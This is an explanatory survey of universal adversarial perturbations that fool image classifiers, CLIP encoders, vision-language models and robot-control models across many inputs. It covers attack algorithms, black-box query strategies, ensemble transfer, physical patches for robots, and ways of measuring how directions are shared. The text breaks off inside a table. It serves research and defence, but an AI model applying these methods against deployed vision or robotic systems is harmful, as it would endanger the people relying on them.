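# Adversarial weaknesses shared across inputs, and how black-box attacks reuse them

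## What does it mean for a weakness to be shared across inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The change is called a perturbation. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take in the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "ostrich". For these models, the perturbation is usually a faint pattern that a person would not notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind back to 1988, and attacks on spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They built an adversarial example from every image they tried, on every network they studied.

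Those attacks treated each image as a separate problem. But a trained model can fail in the same way on many inputs, and then an attacker who has fooled it once knows something useful about the next input. A shared weakness is the direction, pattern or mechanism behind these repeated failures. How much it helps an attacker depends on what carries over from one input to the next. Researchers have used the same few words, especially "universal" and "transferable", for several different things.

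### Perturbations and their budgets

Here, an image is a list x of n numbers, and a perturbation is a list δ of the same length that the attacker adds to x. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ. Most papers measure this size with either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length of δ, √(Σ δᵢ²).

Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, sets the budgets for these pictures at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every value by up to eight brightness steps. The ℓ2 budget limits the overall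 size of the change, so an attacker can change every value by a little over two steps, or a single value by half its range. For ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 classes, the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

Attacks can also succeed with smaller changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, to change the label that Google's image network GoogLeNet gave a photograph. The budgets are meant to be small enough that a person would judge the true label unchanged. Croce and colleagues treat resistance within such a budget as necessary for a robust model, but not sufficient.

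A perturbation has both a size and a direction in the n-dimensional space of images, and its direction greatly affects how much it reduces a classifier's accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pictures of handwritten digits whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

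An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Some papers measure success by comparing the new label with the true one. Much of the work on shared weaknesses instead uses the fooling rate, which is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation, whether or not the original prediction was right.

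### Access, queries and starting from scratch

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient of the model's error, which shows how to change each pixel to increase that error fastest. A black-box attacker has only the target model's outputs. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its weights.

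A query is one input that a black-box attacker sends to the model, together with the model's answer. The model may return a confidence score for every class, scores for the top few classes, or only a label. Scores make the attack much easier because the attacker can change one pixel value slightly, query again, and see how far the score moved. Doing this for every value in a CIFAR-10 picture takes more than 3,000 queries and gives one estimate of the gradient, which is good for one step. Later methods use fewer queries by testing well-chosen random patterns instead of single values.

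When the classifier returns only a label, most small changes to the picture leave that label unchanged. The attacker learns only that the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another, is further away. Attacks of this type therefore usually start on the other side of the boundary, with a picture that already gets the wrong label, and reduce its difference from the original step by step.

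Attackers usually have reasons to limit their queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, lists rate limits, fees, and the wish to avoid suspicion. Queries are unlimited, however, when the model runs in encrypted form on the attacker's own hardware. NIST describes the number of queries as the main difficulty of black-box attacks and says recent methods typically need under 1,000. That is a modest number for one image, but attacking a thousand images at 1,000 queries each would take a million queries.

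An attacker can build adversarial examples without querying the target by using a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that the attacker has full access to. In the setting that *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines, the attacker sends the target nothing until the examples are finished. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report of a public contest, compares using a surrogate with querying the target directly. Training a surrogate takes a lot of work, but it happens only once, and each adversarial example then takes little. Querying the target directly requires no such training but takes much longer per example, so it can be the better choice when the attacker wants only a few.

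In their basic forms, neither approach improves as the attacker works through more inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, point out that an ordinary attack solves a new optimisation problem "from scratch" for every input, so the thousandth image takes about as much work as the first. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, contrast this "fresh" attacker with an "experienced" one, who treats each image as one task in a series and uses what they learned from earlier tasks. They expect the experienced attacker to need fewer queries, which will be true only if the model's failures on different images have something in common.

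### Across inputs and across models

In transfer across inputs, what fools a model at one input also fools, or helps to fool, the same model at another. This is easy to confuse with transfer across models, in which what fools one model at an input also fools a different model at that same input. Either can occur without the other.

| | Same input | Different input |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | Neither. The attacker fits a perturbation to one image on one model and uses it only there. | Transfer across inputs. A pattern that fools a network on some photographs also fools it on photographs the attacker has never tried. |
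| **Different model** | Transfer across models. The attacker builds an adversarial example on a surrogate and sends it unchanged to the target. | Both. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, one pattern computed on a network called VGG-19 changed the labels of more than half the images on each of five other networks. |

In most of the literature, "transferability" refers only to the bottom left cell. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, divides the term into transfer between models, between tasks and between datasets, but has no entry for transfer between inputs. "Universal" is used even less consistently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use it for a perturbation that works on most inputs, and call one "doubly universal" if it also works on other networks. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses "universality" only for transfer across models,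 with a different perturbation for every image. Readers who see either word therefore have to check which cell of the table the experiment belongs to.

### Degrees of sharing

The part of an attack that carries over from one input to another can be large or small. At one extreme, a single perturbation δ within the budget changes the model's answer at most inputs x, so the attacker computes it once and then only adds it to each input. For deep networks, such a δ is called a universal perturbation. Linear models come close to this extreme. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per pixel, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation for that model has the same pattern at every image, with the sign reversed between the two digits. At an ε of 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

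Often the perturbations differ from image to image but are still related. There may be a rule g such that the perturbation δ = g(x) fools the model on most inputs x, and an attacker who has learned g can apply it to a new image immediately. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* uses a trained network as g, which produces a separate perturbation for each image. The perturbation for one image may not fool the model on another. Yin and colleagues coined "example-level adversarial transferability" for the broad idea that perturbations around different images have similar properties. The term covers both identical perturbations and ones that are only related.

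At the other end, the attacker knows only which region to search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this case on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For many images, they computed the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then found the 100 directions that best summarise these perturbations in a space of more than 150,000 dimensions. A random perturbation made from those 100 directions fooled nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same length drawn from all directions. A perturbation optimised to fool as many images as possible fooled 85%. Knowing the region therefore helped considerably, but far less than having the optimised perturbation.

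A single perturbation that works across inputs is also a shared rule, and a shared rule also narrows the search, but the reverse does not follow in either case. The type of sharing affects how many queries an attacker needs. When one perturbation or one good rule works on nearly every input, the first-query success rate, which is the share of inputs on which the attacker's first attempt succeeds, should be high. If only the search region carries over, the attacker still has to search for each input, but over a smaller region. An attack prior is any such advance knowledge, meaning what an attacker believes about promising perturbations before querying the target about a new input.

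### Easy inputs

The same perturbation can fool a model on two images that have no weak direction in common. Some images lie so close to the decision boundary that changes in many directions push them over it. Consistent with this, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, that images far from the boundary took more queries to attack across various methods. Quick success on a batch of easy images may therefore provide no information about the model that would help with a harder image.

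Random noise is a useful comparison. In d dimensions, a random perturbation has to be roughly √d times as long as the shortest successful one to change the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that most ImageNet pictures would need a length of about 20,000, ten times the 2,000 they allowed in the CaffeNet test. The 10% of images that random noise changed the label of in that test were presumably unusually close to the boundary. A common direction is the obvious candidate to explain the rise from 10% to 85%. Ordinary perturbations carry over much less well, since one that the same researchers fitted to a single randomly picked image had a success rate far below 85% on the others.

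The same check applies to transfer across models, where a missing baseline can mislead badly. Szegedy and colleagues gave a heavily regularised linear classifier adversarial digits made for a small neural network. It misclassified 21.1% of them, about the same as its 21.2% error on the unaltered training digits, so this result doesn't show transfer. Another pairing did show transfer: digits made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in a network with two layers of 100 units, which made no errors on the clean digits or on digits with larger random noise.

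### One trained model, or one architecture

"The same model" can mean the same architecture or the same trained weights. The architecture specifies the number, type and order of the layers, and the weights are the numbers that training fills in. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs of one architecture on one dataset end with different weights. A claim that a weakness is shared across inputs may hold for only one set of trained weights or for every model trained with that architecture. The difference matters to an attacker because a defender can retrain the model, which changes its weights but not its architecture.

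Writers often don't distinguish between a network's design and its weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report how well perturbations transfer between architectures, but they compare only one trained network of each design, so any drop in effectiveness could come from the change in design or in weights. Szegedy and colleagues group the number of layers and the initial weights together as differences between their networks.

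*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) concerns Magika, the classifier that Gmail used to identify an attachment's file type and route it to the right malware scanner. The researchers trained substitute models that differed from Magika in their starting weights and the order of the training data. Files altered to fool one of these substitutes also fooled Magika, though less often than files altered using Magika directly.

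*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* adds a second architecture. Its source model was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. The targets were four more ResNet-18s, trained with different settings, and four vision transformers, which have a quite different design. Of the perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures that the source misclassified, the other ResNets also misclassified 82–91%, and the transformers 73–81%. Both ranges are inflated by pictures that are easy to misclassify. Of all the perturbed pictures, including those the source got right, the ResNets misclassified 48–58% and the transformers 43–51%. The gap between these rates and the earlier ones suggests that models with different weights share a fair part of the weakness, and models with different designs share a somewhat smaller part.

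Both experiments, however, test each perturbation only on the input it was made for, so they do not show whether a weakness shared across inputs survives retraining. That would require finding the common direction on one trained model and testing it on many new inputs to a second model of the same architecture.

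## Can one perturbation fool a model on most inputs?

For most image models that researchers have tested, a single perturbation can fool the model on most inputs, provided the attacker has the model itself or enough similar models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first found such perturbations for deep networks in 2016. Later researchers found them for vision transformers, for the image encoders inside vision-language models and, as visible patches, for models that control robots.

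The 2016 definition has two conditions. A perturbation v is universal for a classifier k if

- ‖v‖p ≤ ξ, and
- P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for an image x drawn at random from natural images.

Here ξ is the perturbation budget, and δ is the share of images on which the attacker accepts failure. (In the previous section, δ stood for the perturbation itself.) The attacker's choice of δ determines what counts as "most". For example, setting δ to 0.2 requires a fooling rate of at least 80%.

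### The original algorithm

The algorithm builds v from many small pushes, each computed for one image.

1. Start with v = 0 and a set X of training images.
2. Take an image x from X and add the current v. If the label has already changed, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push Δv, measured in ℓ2, that takes x + v across the decision boundary. The researchers use an attack called DeepFool for this step. It treats the nearby boundary as flat, steps straight towards it, and repeats until the label changes.
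4. Add Δv to v.
5. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that fits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, this means cutting every value above 10 down to 10, and raising every value below −10 to −10.
6. After a pass through X, measure the fooling rate on X. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise make another pass.

The algorithm usually needs several passes because a push that fools the model on one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, as can the cut in step 5. It isn't guaranteed to succeed. If different images needed pushes in unrelated directions, v would reach its size limit long before it fooled the model on most of them.

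### Results on images the attacker had not used

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, about ten per class. The ℓ∞ budget was 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, two and a half times the RobustBench budget for ImageNet, but the perturbations were still hard to see. They then added each perturbation to the 50,000 validation pictures, which they had not used to compute it. The fooling rates were 77.8% for VGG-19, 78.3% for VGG-16, 78.9% for GoogLeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, 93.3% for CaffeNet and 93.7% for VGG-F.

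The fooling rates were at most two percentage points higher on the 10,000 images that the algorithm had used, so the perturbations were not merely fitted to those images. An ℓ2 budget of 2,000, about 4% of the average image's ℓ2 norm, gave similar rates of 82% to 90%.

All six networks date from 2015 or earlier, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The algorithm is also old. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) explains that it converges slowly because it handles one image at a time and relies on DeepFool, one of the slower attacks. Newer methods update the perturbation like the weights of a network, repeatedly computing a gradient over a batch of images and taking a small step.

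Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, use a method of this kind. A network's last layer computes the class scores from a list of numbers called features. Their attack changes the perturbation so that the features of the perturbed picture become as different as possible from those of the original. With the same budget of 10, it beat the original algorithm's fooling rates even when it used only 32 pictures:

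| Network | Original algorithm, 10,000 pictures | Feature attack, 32 pictures | Feature attack, 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 87.9% | 91.5% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.6% | 95.6% |

The last column may be slightly too high, because Ye and colleagues seem to have fitted and tested those perturbations on the same 50,000 pictures. This overlap can hardly affect the results for perturbations fitted on 32 pictures, since nearly all the test pictures were new.

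### How many images does the attacker need?

The original algorithm depended much more on the number of images. With 500 images, it fooled GoogLeNet on just over 30% of the validation set. That was still notable because 500 images could include examples of at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Much of this dependence came from the algorithm. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compares the original algorithm with its own method on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. With 500 pictures, the original algorithm had a fooling rate of 48.7% and the new method had 96.1%. Ye and colleagues' fooling rate fell by less than one percentage point on each of six networks when they used one picture per class instead of 50.

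An attacker can compute such a perturbation without real photographs. One approach looks for a perturbation that makes the units in every layer respond as strongly as possible, which disrupts what the network normally extracts from a picture. Another uses artificial jigsaw patterns, and the survey lists fooling rates for it from 65% on ResNet-152 to 91% on AlexNet. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) lists a rate of 96.7% on AlexNet for a more recent method of this type. Keeping the training data secret therefore gives little protection once an attacker has the weights.

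### Dominant labels

An untargeted perturbation sends most pictures to a few wrong labels, though in principle it could send each picture to a different one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of GoogLeNet's labels, with an arrow from label i to label j whenever the perturbation moved most pictures of class i to j. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to the same "dominant label", which the algorithm had not been set to target.

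Ye and colleagues found that VGG-16 labeled 93% of the perturbed pictures "brain coral", which would normally account for about 0.1% of them. The most common label was assigned to 35% of the pictures on AlexNet, 51% on ResNet-50, and 64% to 79% on three vision transformers. The researchers also gave each of nine networks the perturbation without a photograph, and each network assigned it the same label it had most often given the perturbed pictures.

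Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They compared all the class scores VGG-19 produced for a photograph, for a perturbation, and for the two added together. With a universal perturbation, the combined scores correlated more closely with those of the perturbation than with those of the photograph. With a perturbation made for one image, the reverse was true. They conclude that a universal perturbation has features of its own and that the photograph acts like background noise. Their main analysis used one randomly chosen photograph, but Ye and colleagues' test with the perturbation alone points the same way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested a different but compatible explanation, that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them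 easy to reach from many starting points.

### One network has many universal perturbations

The perturbation that the original algorithm finds depends on the order in which it visits the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images five times and obtained five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. They compared each pair by its normalised inner product, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. No pair exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees.

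The differences arise because the algorithm stops at the first perturbation that reaches the target fooling rate, rather than searching for the smallest or most effective one. Its early updates therefore largely determine which perturbation it finds. Many solutions can exist even if they all come from a small region of the space of images. For example, the 100 directions that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extracted from CaffeNet span a space that can hold 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations.

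The five perturbations look similar, so they have more in common than their inner products suggest. Two copies of the same texture can have an inner product near zero if one is shifted by a few pixels. Because the perturbations still vary, training a network to ignore one known perturbation leaves an attacker many others to use.

### Vision transformers

Universal perturbations also work on vision transformers, though usually somewhat less well than on convolutional networks. Convolutional networks, which include all the networks in the 2016 experiments, slide small filters across a picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square pieces and lets every piece exchange information with the others. At a budget of 10/255, Ye and colleagues fooled three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers, on 93%, 83% and 86% of pictures. They fooled two convolutional networks, similar in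 size to the smaller DeiT models, on 95% and 96%. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports success rates of 94% and 85% for two other transformers when the attacker has full access to the model.

The choice of attack matters more on transformers than on convolutional networks. An older method that nearly matched Ye and colleagues' attack on convolutional networks reached a fooling rate of only 69% on the largest DeiT, 16 points below theirs. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) also notes that attacks designed for convolutional networks have limits on transformers. A low fooling rate on a new architecture may therefore mean only that nobody has adapted the attack to it yet.

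### CLIP and vision-language models

CLIP, a method OpenAI published in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that they turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. The encoders can then classify a picture without further training, by finding the class name whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, use a CLIP image encoder to process the pictures.

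In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used a pool of 64 encoders to compute one perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255, then tested it on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool. Each step of the computation used 16 encoders from the pool, mostly those the perturbation was fooling least, and changed the perturbation to push each picture's encoding further from its original position.

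They measure success by the share of the model's original accuracy that the perturbation removes, rather than by the fooling rate. The average loss across the nine encoders was 63% on ImageNet, 88% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on STL-10, another set of everyday objects. The average over eight datasets was 76%, compared with 48% for a perturbation computed from a single encoder.

Dominant labels appeared again, but not on every dataset. With one of OpenAI's encoders, 99% of the perturbed pictures from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, were labeled "ray". On ImageNet, the most common label, "jay", accounted for only 18%, so a perturbation can ruin a model's accuracy without making it give most pictures the same label.

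The same perturbation damaged four vision-language models, though less evenly. Huang and colleagues scored the models' captions for COCO photographs against human captions. BLIP-2's score fell by 64%, OpenFlamingo's by 53%, LLaVA's by 30% and MiniGPT-4's by 29%. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same image encoder, so the damage also depends on the rest of the model. On questions about photographs taken by blind people, MiniGPT-4's score fell by only 4%. The perturbation resembles buildings mixed with fragments of lettering, and the models often described the altered pictures as book or album covers.

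These four models date from 2023 and are far weaker than the commercial models of 2026, so the results do not show how well the newer models would resist such attacks. Work on open models has continued. *LAMP* (2026) applies universal perturbations to models that compare several pictures at once, and reports a 70% success rate against one defended model. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a universal text change that puts the same replacement word into every caption.

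Adversarial training can make an encoder much harder to fool this way. Two CLIP encoders adversarially trained at 2/255 lost only 13% and 7% of their accuracy under Huang and colleagues' ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Patches and robots

A patch attack replaces only a small part of the picture. The attacker can use any colours within the patch, so the budget limits the patch's area rather than the change to each pixel. The patch is usually visible, and its budget is not comparable to a per-pixel limit of 10/255.

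Huang and colleagues also made patches for CLIP. A patch computed from 64 encoders removed 96% of accuracy on average, even on the two adversarially trained encoders, while one computed from 16 encoders removed only 50%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of using more encoders, because the researchers also reduced the penalty on patch size for the larger pool.

Patches suit attacks on robots, since an attacker can place one in front of a camera. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and returns movements for a robot arm. A universal attack on such a model has to work across tasks and from one video frame to the next as the view changes. To prepare for this, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, paste the patch at a random position, rotation and slant in every frame while they compute it. They use one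 surrogate model and try to change the visual features it passes to the part that chooses the movement. In their tests in simulation and on physical robots, the patch worked across models, tasks and viewpoints.

Two later designs extend the idea. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) computes the pattern from the model's outputs alone and wraps it around a ball in the robot's workspace. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to make the robot take a particular action whenever the patch is in view.

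### Choosing the wrong answer

Researchers judge a targeted universal perturbation by its targeted fooling rate, the share of inputs that receive the exact label the attacker wants. This rate is lower than the ordinary fooling rate, and the gap varies widely between networks. Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested eight target classes at a budget of 10. On VGG-16, their perturbations changed the label of 92% of pictures and gave 75% the target label. On AlexNet, they changed the label of 89% but gave only 47% the target label.

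A targeted attack's success also depends on the target class. With Ye and colleagues' method, VGG-16 assigned the target label to between 73% and 84% of pictures for ten randomly chosen classes. The figure was 94% for "brain coral", the dominant label in the untargeted attack.

A larger perturbation budget narrows the gap. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) reached over 80% success on CIFAR-10 with almost invisible perturbations, and close to 100% with perturbations more than twice that size. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) found that targeted success on CIFAR-10 follows an S-shaped curve as the perturbation grows. A modest cut in the budget can therefore greatly reduce the success rate where the curve is steep, so results at 10/255 or 12/255 are a poor guide to results at 4/255.

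For CLIP encoders, the attacker can use any sentence as the target. Huang and colleagues tried ten, including "A great white shark flying over a bridge". They added the sentence to the list of class names and counted a success when the encoder placed the perturbed picture nearest to it. On the nine encoders that they had not used to make the perturbations, the attack succeeded for 57% of ImageNet pictures and practically all CIFAR-10 pictures. The CIFAR-10 figure can't be fairly compared with the 88% loss of accuracy in the untargeted test, because that loss has a limit. A perturbation that makes an encoder label every picture "ship" leaves the real ships correctly labelled, so with ten equally common classes it cannot remove much more than 90% of the accuracy.

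Getting unseen models to give the chosen label is a change from 2020, when Zhang and colleagues tested a perturbation designed to make AlexNet label images "sea lion." It changed 55% of GoogLeNet's labels, but GoogLeNet labeled only 0.01% of the images "sea lion."

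## How is correlation across inputs measured?

A high fooling rate means that one perturbation works on most inputs, but it doesn't measure how many weak directions those inputs share. A low rate may only mean that the attack was poor. Researchers therefore also compare the perturbations that work at different inputs, and how the network responds to them.

### Cross-input matrices

The most direct measure is a cross-input matrix. The researcher makes a perturbation for each of n inputs, scales the perturbations to the same size, and adds each one to every input. The entry in row i and column j records whether the perturbation made for input i fools the model on input j. The diagonal entries are ordinary attacks, and the rest show transfer across inputs. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) calls this "cross-image" transferability, and *A Survey on Transferability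 of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls it transferability "across image samples".

The scaling matters because the shortest perturbation for an image only just crosses the decision boundary near that image, and is often too short to cross it near other images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled one image's perturbation to the length of the universal perturbation before testing it on the validation set, which amounts to measuring one row of the matrix.

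For example, suppose images A, B and C each lie at distance 1 from their own flat decision boundary, and the shortest paths across point at 0, 26 and −18 degrees in the same plane. A perturbation of length 1.2 moves an image towards its boundary by 1.2 times the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and that image's shortest path. The model misclassifies the image if this distance exceeds 1.

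| Perturbation made for | Moves A by | Moves B by | Moves C by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0°) | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| B (26°) | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| C (−18°) | 1.14 | 0.86 | 1.20 |

Four of the six off-diagonal entries exceed 1. All six would be zero if the three shortest vectors were perpendicular.

The matrix can understate sharing because it contains only perturbations made for single inputs. At a length of 1.1, A's perturbation would move B by 0.99 and fail, but a new perturbation at 4 degrees would fool the model on all three images. The matrix also grows quickly, since 1,000 images require a million tests.

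### Singular values of the normal vectors

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked at the directions themselves. For each image x, they computed the shortest perturbation r(x) that changes the label. This perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary where it meets it, so dividing it by its length gives a normal vector of length 1. They placed these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix:

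N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖₂ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖₂ ]

The singular values of N show how the normals are spread over different directions. The first direction is the one with the largest sum of squared cosines between it and the normals, and the first singular value is the square root of that sum. The second singular value is defined the same way, using only directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The squares of all the singular values add up to n, so if the first few are large and the rest are small, the normals lie mostly in the space spanned by a few directions.

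In the example, the columns are (1, 0), (0.90, 0.44) and (0.95, −0.31). The singular values are about 1.65 and 0.53, and their squares are 2.72 and 0.28, so the first direction, at about 2 degrees, accounts for 91% of the sum of squares. Three perpendicular normals would give singular values of 1, 1 and 1, and no direction would account for more than a third. A perturbation that crossed all three boundaries would have to be √3 (about 1.73) times as long as the shortest one for a single image, whereas 1.08 times is enough in the original example.

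For CaffeNet, the singular values of N fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. Most of the normals therefore lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images, though it can still have many. In a linear classifier with L classes, every normal is a difference between two classes' weights, so the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions, or 999 for ImageNet. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) reports that the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes.

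The singular values of N do not depend on the sign of each normal. Two opposite normals give singular values of √2 and 0, just as two identical ones do. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes, N has only one non-zero singular value, yet a fixed perturbation can fool the classifier on only half the inputs, because it pushes the other half away from the boundary. The 2017 analysis therefore distinguishes a universal vector, which the attacker always adds, from a universal direction, which the attacker may add or subtract. N also does not include each image's distance from the boundary, since every column has length 1.

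Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, use only inputs to which a two-class model gives the same label, to avoid mixing opposite signs. They take the direction of the model's gradient at each input and compute what share of the variation lies in the top k directions. Their theorems about fooling rates are based on this share. They subtract the average direction first, which can be misleading. If every gradient pointed the same way, nothing would remain after the subtraction, even though the inputs shared that direction perfectly.

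### Testing the shared directions on new images

The singular values describe only the images used to build N, so the directions still need testing on other images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this test on CaffeNet, giving every perturbation an ℓ2 length of 2,000. Random vectors from the span of N's first 100 singular directions fooled nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random noise and 85% for the optimised perturbation.

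Rough arithmetic helps explain the 38%. The paper's estimate that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 implies that the shortest perturbation for a typical image has a length of about 50. A random vector of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional subspace typically has a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any normal in that subspace. This is enough to cross the boundary, but half the time the component points away from it. If the boundaries were flat and the normals lay entirely within the subspace, about 40% of images would change label. A random vector of the same length from the whole space has a component of only about 5, a tenth of the distance to the boundary for a typical image.

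The 38% is therefore a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve by searching the subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues define the fooling rate of a subspace more generously, as the share of inputs whose label can be changed by at least one perturbation within the subspace and the budget. Because the perturbation can differ for each input, this measure needs a different baseline. Even in a random 100-dimensional subspace, the shortest successful perturbation for a typical ImageNet picture would be about 20,000/√100 = 2,000 long, which is the whole budget in the CaffeNet test. An attacker could thus succeed on many images by searching 100 directions chosen without any knowledge of the model. To show that inputs share weaknesses, the chosen subspace must have a higher fooling rate than a random one of the same size.

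With k = 1, there is only one direction to use, so no search is needed. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the top direction from 1,000 examples and used it as a universal perturbation on a separate test set, for instance with a network that tells handwritten 0s from 8s. The top direction accounted for much more of the variation than any other, and its fooling rate rose rapidly with the budget.

A test on new images can also show what N does not capture. The 2017 analysis compared two subspaces for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The first came from the normals, and the second contained directions in which the decision boundary bends towards many images, so that a perturbation reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat boundary. The second subspace was computed from only 100 images, but random vectors from it fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. Vectors of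 the same length from the first subspace fooled it less often.

### How much a single perturbation loses

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, reduce alignment to one number. They study attacks in which a single perturbation makes a model do a different task, such as making an ImageNet classifier recognise handwritten digits. For each input, they compute the gradient gᵢ of the error that the attacker wants to reduce. Their measure is

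r = ‖(1/n) Σ gᵢ‖₁ / ((1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. It is 0 if the gradients cancel out completely, and 1 if they don't cancel at all. For small perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget, r is the fraction of the attack's effect that remains when the attacker has to use one perturbation for every input instead of the best one for each. Unlike the singular values of N, it takes account of sign. Across fourteen tasks, they found that alignment correlated with whether the attack succeeded.

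The measure can equal 1 even when the gradients are perpendicular, as with (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0, 0.5), has an ℓ1 norm of 1, the same as each gradient. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so one perturbation can change the third pixel to attack the first image and the first pixel to attack the second, each by the full amount allowed. Under an ℓ2 budget, a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the other, and the corresponding ratio is 0.71. How easily one perturbation can exploit the same set of weaknesses can therefore depend on how the budget measures size.

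### Responses inside the network

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, measure how strongly one perturbation disturbs a hidden layer across many images. The layer's Jacobian J(x) lists how much each of the layer's outputs changes when each pixel of x changes slightly, so a small perturbation δ changes the outputs by about J(x)δ. They stack the Jacobians for 64 images into one tall matrix and look for the δ of a given ℓ∞ size that produces the largest total change. This δ is a generalised singular vector, and the size of the change is its singular value. By their estimate, the full matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so they find δ without storing it, by repeatedly multiplying a trial perturbation by the Jacobians and their transposes until it converges.

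They scaled the resulting perturbations to an ℓ∞ size of 10 and tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures:

| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
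| Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

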